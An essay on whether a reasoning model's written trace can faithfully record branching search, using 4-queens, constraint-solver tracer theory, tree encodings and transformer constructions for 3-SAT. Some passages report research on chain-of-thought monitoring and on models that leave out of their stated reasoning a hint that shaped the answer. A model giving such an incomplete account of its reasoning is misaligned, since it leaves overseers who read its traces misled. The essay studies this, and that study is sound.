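# Can a Sequential Reasoning Trace Faithfully Represent Branching Search and Backtracking?

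## Search, backtracking and the two questions about a written trace

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives its answer. The trace is a single sequence of text, but many of the problems people give these models involve branching search. To fill in a timetable or solve a hard Sudoku, for example, a person or program often has to guess, follow the guess until it fails, then go back and guess differently. These attempts form a tree, which raises two separate questions. The first is whether a sequence of text can represent such a tree, and the second is whether the traces that models write represent the search that produced their answers.

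Guess-and-return search is routine in constraint programming, the branch of computer science that builds general solvers for problems made of rules and unknowns. These solvers work mechanically, so an observer can inspect every step. That makes them useful for defining terms before turning to language models.

### A small search in full

Rossi, van Beek and Walsh (2007), in *Constraint Programming*, define a constraint satisfaction problem as a set of variables, a domain of possible values for each variable, and constraints on which values can occur together. Their example is a university's exam schedule. The variables are the times and rooms of the exams, and one constraint is that two exams with a student in common cannot take place at the same time. A solution gives every variable a value from its domain and satisfies every constraint.

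The 4-queens puzzle is about the smallest problem of this kind that still requires some search. The task is to place four queens on a 4×4 board so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. If each column holds one queen and Qi is the row of the queen in column i, each variable has the domain {1, 2, 3, 4}. For every pair of columns i and j, the constraints are Qi ≠ Qj (different rows) and |Qi − Qj| ≠ |i − j| (different diagonals). There are 256 ways to assign the four variables, and 24 of them put the queens in different rows. Two of those 24 are solutions, according to *BeyondBench* (2025), a test of language models that also includes larger versions of the puzzle.

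A solver could run through all 256 cases, but it is far more efficient to alternate between two operations. The first is propagation, which removes values that the constraints already rule out. The version used here is forward checking. As Kumar (1992) describes it in *Algorithms for Constraint-Satisfaction Problems*, whenever a variable receives a value, the solver deletes every conflicting value from the domains of the unassigned variables. If a domain shrinks to one value, the solver assigns that forced value and checks forward from it in turn, continuing until it can remove nothing more.

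The second operation is guessing, in which the solver tries one of several remaining values. The place where it does this is called a choice point. If propagation later empties a domain, no solution fits all the guesses made so far, and the solver backtracks. It undoes the latest guess, restores the domains as they were at that choice point, and tries another value there. If none is left, it goes back to the previous choice point.

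Suppose the solver tries columns from left to right and rows in increasing order. At the start every domain is full and there is nothing to propagate, so it guesses Q1=1. That leaves {3, 4} for Q2, {2, 4} for Q3 and {2, 3} for Q4. It then guesses Q2=3. A queen there attacks rows 2, 3 and 4 of the next column, so Q3 has no values left and the branch fails. The solver undoes Q2=3, restores 2 and 4 to the domain of Q3, and tries Q2=4. Now Q3 must be 2 and Q4 must be 3, but those two queens would share a diagonal, so assigning Q3=2 leaves no values for Q4.

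Both alternatives under Q1=1 have failed, so the solver returns to the root, restores all the domains and tries Q1=2. Q2 must then be 4, which leaves only row 1 for Q3 and then only row 3 for Q4, so the solver doesn't have to guess again. UMBC's lecture slides, *Constraint Satisfaction*, go through the same branches, with stronger propagation in the last one, and reach the same solution.

| Node | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Outcome |
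|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | choice point |
| Q1=1 | 1 | 3, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 3 | choice point |
| Q1=1, Q2=3 | 1 | 3 | empty | 2 | dead end |
| Q1=1, Q2=4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | empty | dead end |
| Q1=2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | solution |

The five rows of the table are the five nodes of the search tree. *Backtracking Search Algorithms* (van Beek, 2006) describes backtracking search as a depth-first traversal of a tree that is generated during the search. To continue, the solver needs only the search state rather than the whole tree: the current domains, the open choice points, and the alternatives already tried at each. While working on Q2=4, for instance, it must keep a record that Q2=3 has failed, or it could repeat that branch. It must also record that rows 2, 3 and 4 are still untried for Q1, or it could stop too early and report that the puzzle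 has no solution.

The count of five nodes is specific to this solver. The naive algorithm with which van Beek begins places queens one at a time, checks for attacks only after each placement, and makes 26 placements before reaching 2, 4, 1, 3. A forward-checking solver that opened a node for each forced value, as well as for each guess, would have a tree of nine nodes. A solver with stronger propagation needs only three, because it also compares the undecided columns with one another and so rules out Q1=1 without guessing Q2. Van Beek shows the same effect with six queens. Below one pair of opening guesses, forward checking visits five nodes, while the stronger method, which maintains arc consistency, visits one. A record of the search for a puzzle's solution is therefore always a record of a particular solver's search, at some level of detail.

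Work on language models uses the word "backtracking" more loosely. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, describe it as a way for models to correct their mistakes by thinking out loud and exploring alternative paths. That description covers a solver's return to a choice point, but it can also cover other things, such as rechecking. Suppose a model writes that Q1=1, Q2=4 and Q3=2 leave no room for the last queen, then checks the diagonals again and finds the same conflict. It has rechecked its work without undoing a guess or trying an alternative. The sentence that introduces this recheck may be worded exactly like one that introduces a real return to an earlier guess.

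### How a reasoning model writes

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict text that people wrote. To make a reasoning model, they then train it further, by trial and reward, to work at length before answering. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that this unlocks the capability of pretrained models "to form their own chains of thought". Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the reward in this second stage typically depends on the final answer, and the trace is shaped only by what it contributes to that answer. The training therefore rewards a trace for being useful but does not directly reward it for being accurate.

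The trace can be useful because the model reads it back. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the process as a recursion. Let S₀ be the user's question and M the computation that the model performs to produce one token. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means that the new token goes on the end of the text so far. Each round takes the whole text as its input, adds one token and hands the longer text to the next round. Nothing else passes between rounds. (Models do keep a cache of intermediate results, but it saves time only: everything in it could be computed again from the tokens.) Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds. In each interval the person can read the board and add one word. Whatever is to survive the next reset has to be on the board in some form.

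In the puzzle, this means that a model halfway through a written search has no separate list of failed branches. To avoid trying Q2=3 again, it must find in the text that this branch failed, or work that out again. The trace is both working memory and a report to the reader, but training rewards only its use as memory.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable step such as written text. For a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, this length is roughly proportional to the number of layers. Because the length is limited, a long enough chain of dependent steps has to go through the text somewhere.

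Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) found in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that their version of the measure has grown slowly in models with published weights, though they warn that some newer designs could raise it a lot. The matter became a public controversy in September 2026, when The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique would make OpenAI's Astra reveal less of its thinking. In a statement that Sheffield and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief scientist responded that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, a search of many dependent steps still has to leave something in the text. But a puzzle as small as 4-queens may well leave nothing, since a model could find the answer within a few tokens' worth of computation or remember it.

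### Could a text record the search, and does this one?

The first question, which concerns texts rather than models, is whether any sequence of sentences could record a search like the one in the table, including its dead ends and returns, so that a reader could tell at each point which guesses were in force and which alternatives were still open. A depth-first solver visits one node at a time, so the text could list its moves down and up the tree in order. It would also have to let the reader recover the domains that each move up restores and the alternatives it reopens.

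The second question is whether a given text records the computation that a given model used to produce its answer. A yes to the first question does not settle this. Suppose a model writes out the 4-queens run above correctly, including the dead ends. It may have needed each line to produce the next, or it may have memorized the solution 2, 4, 1, 3 from its training data and written the failed branches because worked solutions usually contain some. The text could be identical in both cases. A model can also leave out search that it did perform, for example by rejecting Q1=1 internally and writing only that Q1=2 looks promising.

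A model can depend on its text as memory even if the text is not a true record of how it reached its answer. Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number is computed from all those before it. A program that writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14 and then 42 needs the earlier numbers to compute the last one, but the list doesn't show how the program computed it. A second program could compute two numbers at a time and write down only every other one. A third could add 10 to each number before writing it and subtract 10 when reading it back, so that its list begins 11, 11, 12, 15. All three lists work equally well as memory, but a reader who took the third at face value would be wrong about every number in it. Korbak and colleagues think present models mostly use words in their ordinary sense because they learned them from human text, but they describe this as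 a tendency of current training, not a guarantee.

Informally, a trace is faithful if it accurately describes how the answer was produced and omits nothing that mattered to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, require a faithful trace to identify the factors that caused the answer and describe correctly how they fit together, but accept that it will leave out much of the internal computation. For constraint solvers, Deransart (2011), in *Generic Traces and Constraints, GenTra4CP revisited*, gives a stricter, formal definition in terms of recovering the solver's states from its trace. Under either definition, faithfulness differs from correctness, since a faithful trace of a flawed search includes the search's mistakes.

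Models' stated reasoning can fail this test by omission. Barez and colleagues review an experiment by Chen and colleagues on two models from early 2025, in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged an answer planted in the prompt only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues note that tests of this type may overstate the problem, but they still think it is real.

People already rely heavily on traces. Korbak and colleagues recommend automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour, which models often state openly. Barez and colleagues used a language model to help sort 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found 217, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, whose method or safety argument depends on the trace being a true account of the model's reasoning.

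Suppose a hospital asks a model for a staff rota and the model answers that no rota satisfies all the rules. The hospital could check a proposed rota line by line, but the claim that none exists depends on every branch having failed. For a supervisor checking that claim, the first question is whether the trace shows which alternatives the search closed and on what grounds. The second question, whether the trace reflects what went on inside the model, hardly matters here, because a complete and correct written search would prove the claim either way. It matters when the supervisor wants to learn about the model itself, such as why it abandoned one promising rota so early or whether it will treat next month's rules the same way. Even a flawless written search would not settle either point if the model decided on other grounds.

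## What constraint programming means by a faithful trace

A supervisor who wants to know why a program abandoned a promising rota needs a record of the program's steps, and so does a programmer whose constraint solver is slow or misses solutions. A component called a tracer produces this record by writing down events while the solver runs. In *Rigorous design of tracers*, Ducassé, Langevine and Deransart (2003) complain that existing tracers too often print whatever information is easy to get, "hoping that the users will manage with the holes and the noise". They propose deciding what a reader should be able to learn from a trace before building the tracer. This requires an exact account of what it means to recover a search from a list of events. Pierre Deransart and several co-authors worked out that account over about a decade.

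### Writing events and reading them back

Their account distinguishes the virtual trace, which is the sequence of states the solver passes through, from the actual trace, which is the sequence of events the tracer writes. A full state is usually too large to print at every step, so the events mostly record changes, and the reader has to work out the states from them.

Deransart calls the formal description of this arrangement an observational semantics. It begins with a set of virtual states, some of which can be starting states. Each state lists everything an observer might want to know about the solver at one moment. There is also a finite set of action types, such as removing values from a domain or returning to a choice point. Three functions connect these to the events:

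- The transition function T gives the next state: s′ = T(r, s), where r is the action and s the current state.
- The extraction function E writes the event: a = E(s, r, s′).
- The reconstruction function I reads the event: (r, s′) = I(s, a). Its inputs are the last state the reader has rebuilt and the next event, and its output is the action and the new state.

E maps the virtual trace of a whole run to an actual trace, and I maps the actual trace back to a virtual one. The trace is faithful if no information is lost, that is, if I = E⁻¹.

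*Towards a Generic Framework to Generate Explanatory Traces of Constraint Solving* (Deransart and Oliveira, 2009) gives the example of an idealised rabbit colony whose population follows the Fibonacci numbers. The state is the whole history of the population, starting with 1, 1. After one month it is 1, 1, 2, and after two months it is 1, 1, 2, 3. The tracer writes only the newest number, so the actual trace is 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. A reader who has the starting state can recover every later state exactly by appending these numbers one at a time. Deransart and Oliveira compare the actual trace to a compressed file that its users must be able to decompress.

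Under this definition, whether a trace is faithful depends on whether the reader knows the rule for reading it. Levy and colleagues' Catalan program that adds 10 to every number before writing it down produces a faithful trace for a reader who subtracts 10, but not for one who takes the numbers at face value.

Nobody can check I = E⁻¹ by going through every possible run, but it is enough to check single steps. For every state s that the solver can reach, and every action r that can lead from s to a state s′, the following must hold:

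I(s, E(s, r, s′)) = (r, s′).

In other words, two different moves from the same state must never produce the same event. The proof is by induction on the length of the trace. Before the first event, the reader has the right state because both traces begin with the same state. Suppose the reader has the right state after i events. The tracer computed event i+1 from that state, the solver's next action, and the resulting state, so by the condition, I returns exactly that action and resulting state. The reader therefore has the right state after i+1 events too, and so after any number of events. Conversely, if two different moves from some state produce the same event, even a reader who has the right state cannot tell at that point which move the solver made.

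### The GenTra4CP format

A French research project, OADymPPaC, applied these ideas to constraint solvers in a trace format called GenTra4CP, published in 2004. Four solvers implemented the format, and several analysis tools could then work with all of them after small adjustments, but the format never spread beyond the project. Deransart reports that Simonis and colleagues criticized it for having too many details. His own criticism is that many of the details are optional and have no exact meaning, so implementers felt free to skip them.

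But its core is exact. The solver state has eight parts. Four are the declared variables, the declared constraints, the current domains, and the domain changes the solver has yet to propagate. The other four group the constraints by status. A constraint is active while the solver is applying it and sleeping while it waits for a relevant domain to change. It is solved when it can no longer rule anything out, and rejected when the current domains make it impossible to satisfy.

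The search-tree state consists of the nodes visited so far, a copy of the solver state stored at each node, each node's depth, and the current node. The main events and their attributes are listed below.

| Event | Attributes | What the reader does with it |
|---|---|---|
| choice point | new node | stores the solver state under this node and makes it current |
| back to | node returned to | replaces the solver state with the copy stored there |
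| solution, failure | new node | stores the solver state at a leaf of the tree |
| awake | constraint, domain change that prompted it | moves the constraint from sleeping to active |
| reduce | constraint, variable, values removed, domain changes before and after | removes the values from the variable's domain |
| suspend | constraint | moves the constraint from active to sleeping |
| reject | constraint, domain change that prompted it | moves the constraint from active to rejected |

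The 4-queens run can serve as an example. Let c12 be the constraint between columns 1 and 2, and so on for the other pairs. A guess such as Q1=1 enters the trace as an additional constraint, which the solver posts (puts into force) and then applies. The solver wakes the constraints on the rightmost columns first. Leaving out the set-up and some bookkeeping events, the trace begins like this:

| Events | Attributes | Resulting state |
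|---|---|---|
| choice point | node n0 | all four domains full |
| post, reduce, suspend | guess Q1=1; Q1 loses 2, 3, 4 | Q1 = {1} |
| awake, reduce, suspend | c14; Q4 loses 1, 4 | Q4 = {2, 3} |
| awake, reduce, suspend | c13; Q3 loses 1, 3 | Q3 = {2, 4} |
| awake, reduce, suspend | c12; Q2 loses 1, 2 | Q2 = {3, 4} |
| choice point | node n1 | these domains stored |
| post, reduce, suspend | guess Q2=3; Q2 loses 4 | Q2 = {3} |
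| awake, reduce, suspend | c24; Q4 loses 3 | Q4 = {2} |
| awake, reduce, reject | c23; Q3 loses 2, 4 | Q3 empty |
| failure | node n2 | dead end stored |
| back to | node n1 | Q2 = {3, 4}, Q3 = {2, 4}, Q4 = {2, 3} |
| post, reduce, suspend | guess Q2=4; Q2 loses 3 | Q2 = {4} |

The trace takes 28 events to reach the third guess. The "back to" event restores three domains at once without listing them, because the reader already has a copy under n1. It does not change the list of nodes, so n2 stays on record. Its stored state includes the guess Q2=3, so the reader knows that the solver has already tried this alternative. Langevine, Deransart and colleagues (2001), in *Prototyping clp(fd) Tracers*, rebuilt a 4-queens search tree in this way from an earlier version of the format. Their solver looked for all solutions, and the tree has three choice points, four failures and two solutions.

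### What each attribute contributes

Suppose the "back to" event no longer names n1. Choice points n0 and n1 are both open, and a return to either would now produce the same event, so the step condition fails. The next guess, Q2=4, does not show which one the solver returned to, because a solver back at the root, with Q1 undecided again, could also guess Q2=4. Only the reduce event after that guess distinguishes the two cases. At n1 it removes just the value 3 from the domain of Q2, while at the root it would remove 1, 2 and 3.

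A reader who knows that the solver always works depth-first may not need the node label. The return event in Langevine and colleagues' format has no label, since each return undoes the latest addition, and they remark that a tree is easy to rebuild when the order in which nodes are visited is fixed. The label becomes essential if the solver can jump back over several guesses at once or move freely between branches.

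Prolog programmers had a related disagreement. Prolog is a programming language that answers queries by trying rules in order and backtracking when they fail. Lawrence Byrd introduced its standard trace, the box model, in 1980, and *Observational Semantics of the Prolog Resolution Box Model* (Deransart, Ducassé and Ferrand, 2007) describes it formally. Each goal Prolog has to prove is a box. The trace records a Call when Prolog starts on the goal, an Exit when the goal succeeds, a Fail when there are no more rules to try, and a Redo when Prolog comes back to look for another proof.

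In their example, the query asks for an X that has property p and equals b, where both a and b have the property. The trace runs: Call the query, Call p(X), Exit p(a), Call eq(a,b), Fail eq(a,b), Redo p(a). Prolog tries a, fails, and goes back to try another value. Byrd wanted the trace to show every step of the way back and criticised implementers whose systems jumped straight to the choice point. Deransart and colleagues agree with the implementers, because every box has its own number and a Redo with that number shows exactly where the search has resumed. A reader therefore needs to know the search strategy only if the trace shows neither the steps back nor the point where the search resumes.

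The second attribute to delete is the constraint responsible for a removal. Without it, the reader can still reconstruct every domain and can often infer the constraint. *A Tracer Driver for Versatile Dynamic Analyses of Constraint Logic Programs* (Langevine and Ducassé, 2005) uses a version of the format in which most attributes are optional. In a sample trace from Langevine and Ducassé's slides, constraint 12 becomes active, a variable loses the values 7, 8 and 9, and constraint 12 becomes inactive again. The reduce event omits the constraint, but the reader can infer it because only constraint 12 was active.

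If the awake and suspend events also lose their constraint names, the reader can no longer tell which constraints are sleeping or why a value was removed. In the branch Q1=2, for instance, the queens at Q1=2 and Q2=4 both attack row 4 of column 3. A solver that had placed both before looking at column 3 could have removed that row because of either queen. In some solvers, the reason for a removal affects the search. PaLM, for example, stores a set of constraints explaining each value's removal and uses these explanations when it later restores values.

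Deleting the removed values leaves the trace without any domains, but a reader who knows that c13 has just woken with Q1=1 can still work out that rows 1 and 3 of column 3 are under attack. This tells the reader what the solver ought to remove, which may not be what it does remove. Langevine and colleagues point out that solvers often leave some impossible values in place because finding them all would take too long. For example, a solver that stores only the smallest and largest value of each domain would remove row 1 here but keep row 3, which lies in the middle. The reader therefore needs to know which kind of solver produced the trace.

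A trace can safely omit an attribute if the reader can compute it from the states already rebuilt and reliable knowledge of how the solver works. The trace has to contain more when the reader knows less about the solver.

### Faithful about what?

Nobody needs all twelve parts of the GenTra4CP state at once, so Deransart defines a subtrace, which keeps some parameters of the state together with the action types that use or change them. The kept parameters must not depend on any dropped one, and no dropped action may change a kept parameter. A tracer can leave out propagation and still represent the shape of the search tree faithfully, but to represent the domains faithfully after every step, it must include the reduce events, because those events change the domains.

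Recording only selected information can make a trace much smaller. Langevine and Ducassé traced a solver working on the Golomb ruler problem, which involves placing marks on a ruler so that no two pairs are the same distance apart. The run took less than two seconds and went through 38 million events, and the default trace filled 7.9 gigabytes. A trace with only the posted constraints and the events needed to draw the search tree (choice points, returns, solutions and failures) filled 21 megabytes. A third trace, with complete domains but only at choice points, returns and solutions, filled 111 megabytes.

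The five-row table of the 4-queens search is close to this third kind. It gives the domains at each node exactly, and nothing about the order in which the solver removed values between nodes. Deransart's theory covers such coarser records as derived traces, in which one step can stand for many steps of the original. (A proof log, which has to establish the answer and not retell the search, follows other rules.)

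The chosen parameters can leave out something a reader needs. In the formal version of the Prolog box model, a full state has nine parameters. Deransart and colleagues show how to rebuild four of them: the tree, the current box, the numbering of the boxes and the goal attached to each. The four do not include the list of untried rules in each box. A reader who sees the six events above but not the program therefore learns only at the Redo that p had another alternative. A claim that a trace is faithful is incomplete unless it names the parameters, because a trace can meet the definition, as this one does, and still omit the open alternatives that a solver needs to continue.

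Solvers also differ in what counts as one step, so two traces of the same program can differ in length even though each is accurate about its own solver. When Ducassé and colleagues compared two tracers on the same toy program, one recorded two events to introduce two variables with their proper domains. The other, built into GNU-Prolog, recorded six, because GNU-Prolog first gives each variable a domain of 0 to 268,435,455 and then propagates a constraint to reduce it.

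### From a solver's tracer to a model's text

All of this relies on being able to inspect the solver's internal states. GNU-Prolog has four different procedures for removing values from a domain, and Ducassé and colleagues had to instrument all four so that each produced the same kind of reduce event. They then compared the output by hand with that of a slow prototype derived directly from the formal rules. Such checks matter because tracers can depart from their specifications. Deransart noticed that PaLM's tracer shortened some sequences of events, so PaLM's published description did not match the format after all. He could find the mismatch because he had both the description and the trace.

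When a language model works on 4-queens, we generally cannot identify where in its computation the domain of Q3 shrinks, or even show that the model represents such a domain. We don't know the transition function over search states, and the model may not have search states at all.

An observational semantics does not require complete knowledge of the process. Deransart and colleagues leave out how Prolog selects its rules and matches them to goals, and they stress that the trace's faithfulness does not depend on these parts. The transition function may even be a relation that only lists which states can follow which. A model's trace could therefore be faithful even if nobody knows how the model picks its next guess. But judging faithfulness means comparing the state that the reader rebuilds from the trace with the state that the process was in, and for a model only the rebuilt state is available.

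A solver's trace also differs from a reasoning trace in that it does not feed back into the computation. T takes only an action and a state as inputs, so switching off the tracer saves time without changing the solver's states. Ducassé and colleagues measured an overhead of 5 to 30 percent with tracing on but no output, while programs took 3 to 7.4 times as long with a very detailed trace. If a faulty tracer reported Q1=2 as a dead end, it would mislead the reader, but the solver would still find the solution there.

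A model that writes the same false line takes it as input for everything it writes afterwards, so it may abandon the branch and miss the solution. The line then correctly records what the search did, even though the step it reports is invalid. Omissions also affect the search, because a model has only its text to record failed branches, whereas a solver keeps a separate record. Because the model reads its own trace, researchers can alter a line and see whether the rest of the run changes.

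Any model's text is a faithful trace if we define the virtual state as the text so far. Each token is then an event, and the reader rebuilds the next state by appending it, as in the rabbit example. The model's computation of the next token supplies the transition. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the original question, because a reader can find domains and choice points in a string of tokens only by interpreting the words.

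Only the reading function I carries over from this definition to models. A person, or a program such as a second language model, can read a written search and try to reconstruct the domains, the open choice points and the alternatives already tried after each sentence. If the text determines all of these, then it records a search, for a stated set of parameters and at a stated level of detail. This answers the first of the two questions about a trace without requiring access to the model. The equation I = E⁻¹ does not carry over, because nobody wrote an extraction function E for the model and nobody can test one without knowing the states it would have to report.

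Suppose a model writes, "Try Q1=1. Then Q2=3 leaves nothing for column 3, so go back and try Q2=4." The text omits the point the search returns to, the constraint involved and the values removed. A reader who assumes a depth-first search with forward checking can still fill in these details and every domain. A solver's documentation or code would justify those assumptions, but nothing comparable justifies them for a model, so the reader may have reconstructed states that never occurred.

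## Writing a branching search as one line

In a depth-first search, the instruction "go back and try Q2=4" can omit the place to go back to. A string of letters can record the search's path through its tree, starting at the root, with U for each step down to a new node and D for each return to the parent. The letters stand for "up" and "down" because mathematicians draw the walk as a path that rises with depth in the tree. The five-node tree of the 4-queens search gives the string UUDUDDUD.

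A reader who has only these eight letters can rebuild the tree by keeping track of the current node. U adds a child to the right of any existing ones and moves to it. D moves back to the parent.

| Letter | Finger moves to | Guesses in force |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | root | none |
| U | first child of the root | Q1=1 |
| U | first child of that node | Q1=1, Q2=3 |
| D | back to the parent | Q1=1 |
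| U | second child of that node | Q1=1, Q2=4 |
| D | back to the parent | Q1=1 |
| D | back to the root | none |
| U | second child of the root | Q1=2 |
| D | back to the root | none |

The solver stops when it finds the solution, so it never makes the last move, the final D. That D only completes the word, and a reader could supply it because the walk has to end at the root.

The same method works for every ordered tree, meaning a tree in which the order of the children matters. Dutta, Chakrabarty and Das (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Shows the Path to a Tree*, give a proof of this classical result. A tree with n nodes has n − 1 edges, and the walk follows each edge once in each direction, so the word has 2(n − 1) letters. It contains as many U's as D's, and at no point have there been more D's than U's, because the walk cannot go above the root. Conversely, every word with these two properties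 belongs to exactly one tree. If φ(t) is the word for a tree t, and the subtrees below the root of T are t₁ to tₖ, then

φ(T) = U φ(t₁) D U φ(t₂) D … U φ(tₖ) D.

The first D that brings the walk back to the root marks the end of the first subtree. A reader can cut the word into blocks this way, then cut the inside of each block the same way until nothing is left. In the example, the blocks are UUDUDD and UD. The inside of the first is UDUD, which represents two leaves side by side, and the inside of the second is empty. Of the 256 strings of eight U's and D's, 14 have the two properties, and there are also 14 ordered trees with five nodes.

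The word gives only the shape of the tree. To record the search, each U also needs its guess:

U(Q1=1) U(Q2=3) D U(Q2=4) D D U(Q1=2) D.

The D's still need no label. A reader who knows the puzzle and knows that the solver uses forward checking can now compute the domains at every node. The domain of Q1 also shows that rows 3 and 4 are untried.

Solver traces can contain such words among their other events. In Langevine and colleagues' format, the steps down are "tell" events, which add a constraint, and the unlabelled returns are "told" events. Their sample trace of a program that sorts three numbers has 40 events. Ten are tell and told events, which form the word UUUUDUDDDD, and the other 30 are propagation. The first three U's add the program's own constraints, and the last two are guesses. The first guess, X=2, fails, and the second, X=3, leads to the solution.

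### Transformers that carry out the walk

Even if a text can hold a search, a language model may not be able to write it. Dutta and colleagues show that a transformer can do so in principle, by choosing its weights by hand instead of training them. A transformer uses attention to look up earlier positions in its text, and each separate look-up within a layer is called a head. Their model needs two layers with two heads to perform depth-first search on any graph.

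The first layer counts the current node's unvisited neighbours. If there are any, the model steps down next, and otherwise it returns. In the second layer, one head finds the next unvisited neighbour. For returns, the other head looks up the step at which the walk first reached the parent, and copies the parent's neighbours and the parent's own parent from there. On a tree, the model writes 2(n − 1) steps, one for each letter of the word, and with one extra number per step it writes the word itself. A separate single-layer construction rebuilds the tree from the word, one letter at a time.

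These are existence proofs, and they rest on generous assumptions, especially about attention. In a real transformer, each head scores all earlier positions and returns a weighted average of their contents, so even poor matches contribute a little. Dutta and colleagues assume unique hard attention, in which a head returns only the content of the highest-scoring position, or the earliest one if there is a tie. A head can then look up a parent exactly, however long the text is.

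Each of their written steps is a list of 6n + 3 numbers rather than words. The list includes the current node, its parent, its neighbours and a mark for every node visited so far. Because every step repeats these marks, the model never has to work out from a string of U's and D's which nodes it has visited. The proof shows that depth-first search can proceed from left to right with the written steps as its memory. It does not show whether two layers would be enough if each step were only a U or D.

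Two records can also contain the same information but differ in how easy they are to use. Dutta and colleagues' construction for finding the width of a tree (the largest number of nodes at any one depth) needs three layers if the input is the tree and two if the input is the word. They do not know whether a construction for one form can always be converted into one for the other.

### Guesses and returns in ordinary tokens

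*Can Transformers Reason Logically?* (Pan, Ganesh et al., 2024) gives a construction that writes ordinary tokens and includes propagation. The construction is for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables makes every clause true. Each clause joins up to three variables or negated variables with "or". 3-SAT is a constraint satisfaction problem in which every domain has two values. Propagation here means unit propagation, which uses the fact that if all but one of the entries in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true.

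Pan and colleagues prove that for any p and c there is a transformer with seven layers and five heads that decides every 3-SAT formula with at most p variables and c clauses. It needs at most p·2^(p+1) written steps, a worst case that is exponential in p, and it applies unit propagation to all clauses in one pass. Their example has four variables and six clauses. With numbers for the variables and a minus sign for "not", the clauses are:

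1. −2 or −4 or −1
2. 3 or 4 or −1
3. −1 or −3 or −2
4. 1 or −2 or −4
5. −4 or 2 or 1
6. 1 or −2 or 4

The transformer writes a marker before each guess and a backtrack token after each failure. The table labels these "guess" and "back" and corrects two slips in the published trace.

| Written | Reason |
|---|---|
| guess 2, guess 1, −4, 3, back | clause 1 forces −4, clause 2 then forces 3, and clause 3 fails |
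| guess 2, −1, −4, back | 1 has failed, clause 4 forces −4, and clause 6 fails |
| −2, guess 3, guess 4, 1, satisfiable | 2 has failed, clause 5 forces 1, and all clauses hold |

The moves begin with UUDUDDU, as in the 4-queens search. The second "back" covers two upward steps because both values of variable 1 have now failed under the guess 2. A reader can tell this from the transformer's rule, which is always to return to the last entry marked as a guess and write the opposite without the marker.

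Before it writes that opposite, it copies everything that came earlier in the attempt, so each attempt begins by restating the surviving guesses. The formula and the latest attempt therefore contain the whole search state. Marked entries are open choice points, and unmarked entries are those whose opposites have already been ruled out by propagation or a failed branch. This compact encoding works because each variable has only two values. In 4-queens, where each queen has four possible rows, an unmarked Q1=2 would not show whether rows 3 and 4 were still open.

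One of the slips in the published trace shows how a wrong marker can misdirect the search. The second attempt has a guess marker in front of −1. Under the rule, the next return would go to that entry and replace −1 with 1, which has just failed. The trace correctly goes on to −2 instead.

This transformer's written trace records a search. Because Pan and colleagues chose every weight, they can also prove that the written steps match those of DPLL, a classic procedure for solving such formulas. Their proof does not cover a trained model that writes the same tokens.

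Pan and colleagues also prove that ordinary attention can approximate the exact look-ups of hard attention as closely as necessary if the weights are large enough. They then built the transformer for formulas with up to 20 variables, and it correctly decided all 2,000 formulas in each of 51 test sets. When they scaled the attention scores down too far, more attention went to the wrong positions and the transformer made mistakes, with more mistakes on formulas with more variables. The theorem also requires a larger transformer for larger p, so it does not provide one model for formulas of every size.

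Pan and colleagues got similar results when they trained small language models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, on sets of 500,000 formulas with written searches. They generated the formulas by three methods, one of which produced pairs that differ in a single token but have opposite answers. The models gave the right answer more than 99% of the time on formulas with as many variables as those in training, even when the formulas came from a different method. Every step was valid in 86% to 99% of the traces. But accuracy fell sharply on formulas with more variables than any in training.

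In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) later trained a small transformer on larger formulas, with 50 variables, but used ordinary software for propagation and backtracking. When the model had to do the propagation as well, it solved almost nothing. In their simpler experiment, a transformer learned depth-first traversal reliably only if the trace listed the children already visited at the current node. Dutta and colleagues' number lists and Pan and colleagues' copied guesses provide similar reminders.

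Much larger models also write searches of this kind. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) reports tree search and backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's traces on 3-SAT. In one failed trace, the text returned to an earlier point in the search, but the model lost track of a variable that backtracking had unset, so it did not fully restore the earlier state.

### Leaving depth-first order

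Pan and colleagues' transformer always returns to the latest guess that still has an alternative, but many solvers do not. Suppose a university has one exam slot a day. Maths can be on any weekday, but physics, chemistry and biology must take place by Wednesday, and some students take all four. The solver first puts maths on Monday, which leaves Tuesday and Wednesday for the three sciences. Three exams cannot fit into two days, but forward checking does not detect this because each exam still has two possible days. The solver then guesses days for art and music. Next it tries physics on Tuesday and then on Wednesday, and both fail.

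A solver that backtracks chronologically would now move music to another day, and physics would fail again. It would try every combination of days for art and music before returning to maths. A solver that identifies the cause of the failure can return directly to maths, which is called backjumping.

The two-letter word can still record this if the solver writes every step back toward the root. The search so far is UUUUDUDDDD, where the last four D's lead from the failed physics guess to the root. Two D's would have led to the choice of a day for music. The number of D's therefore identifies where the search returns to, but a single "back" token does not, and by Pan and colleagues' rule a reader would take it to mean a return to the music choice. The word still needs its labels to identify the search, because the sorting program produced the same ten letters.

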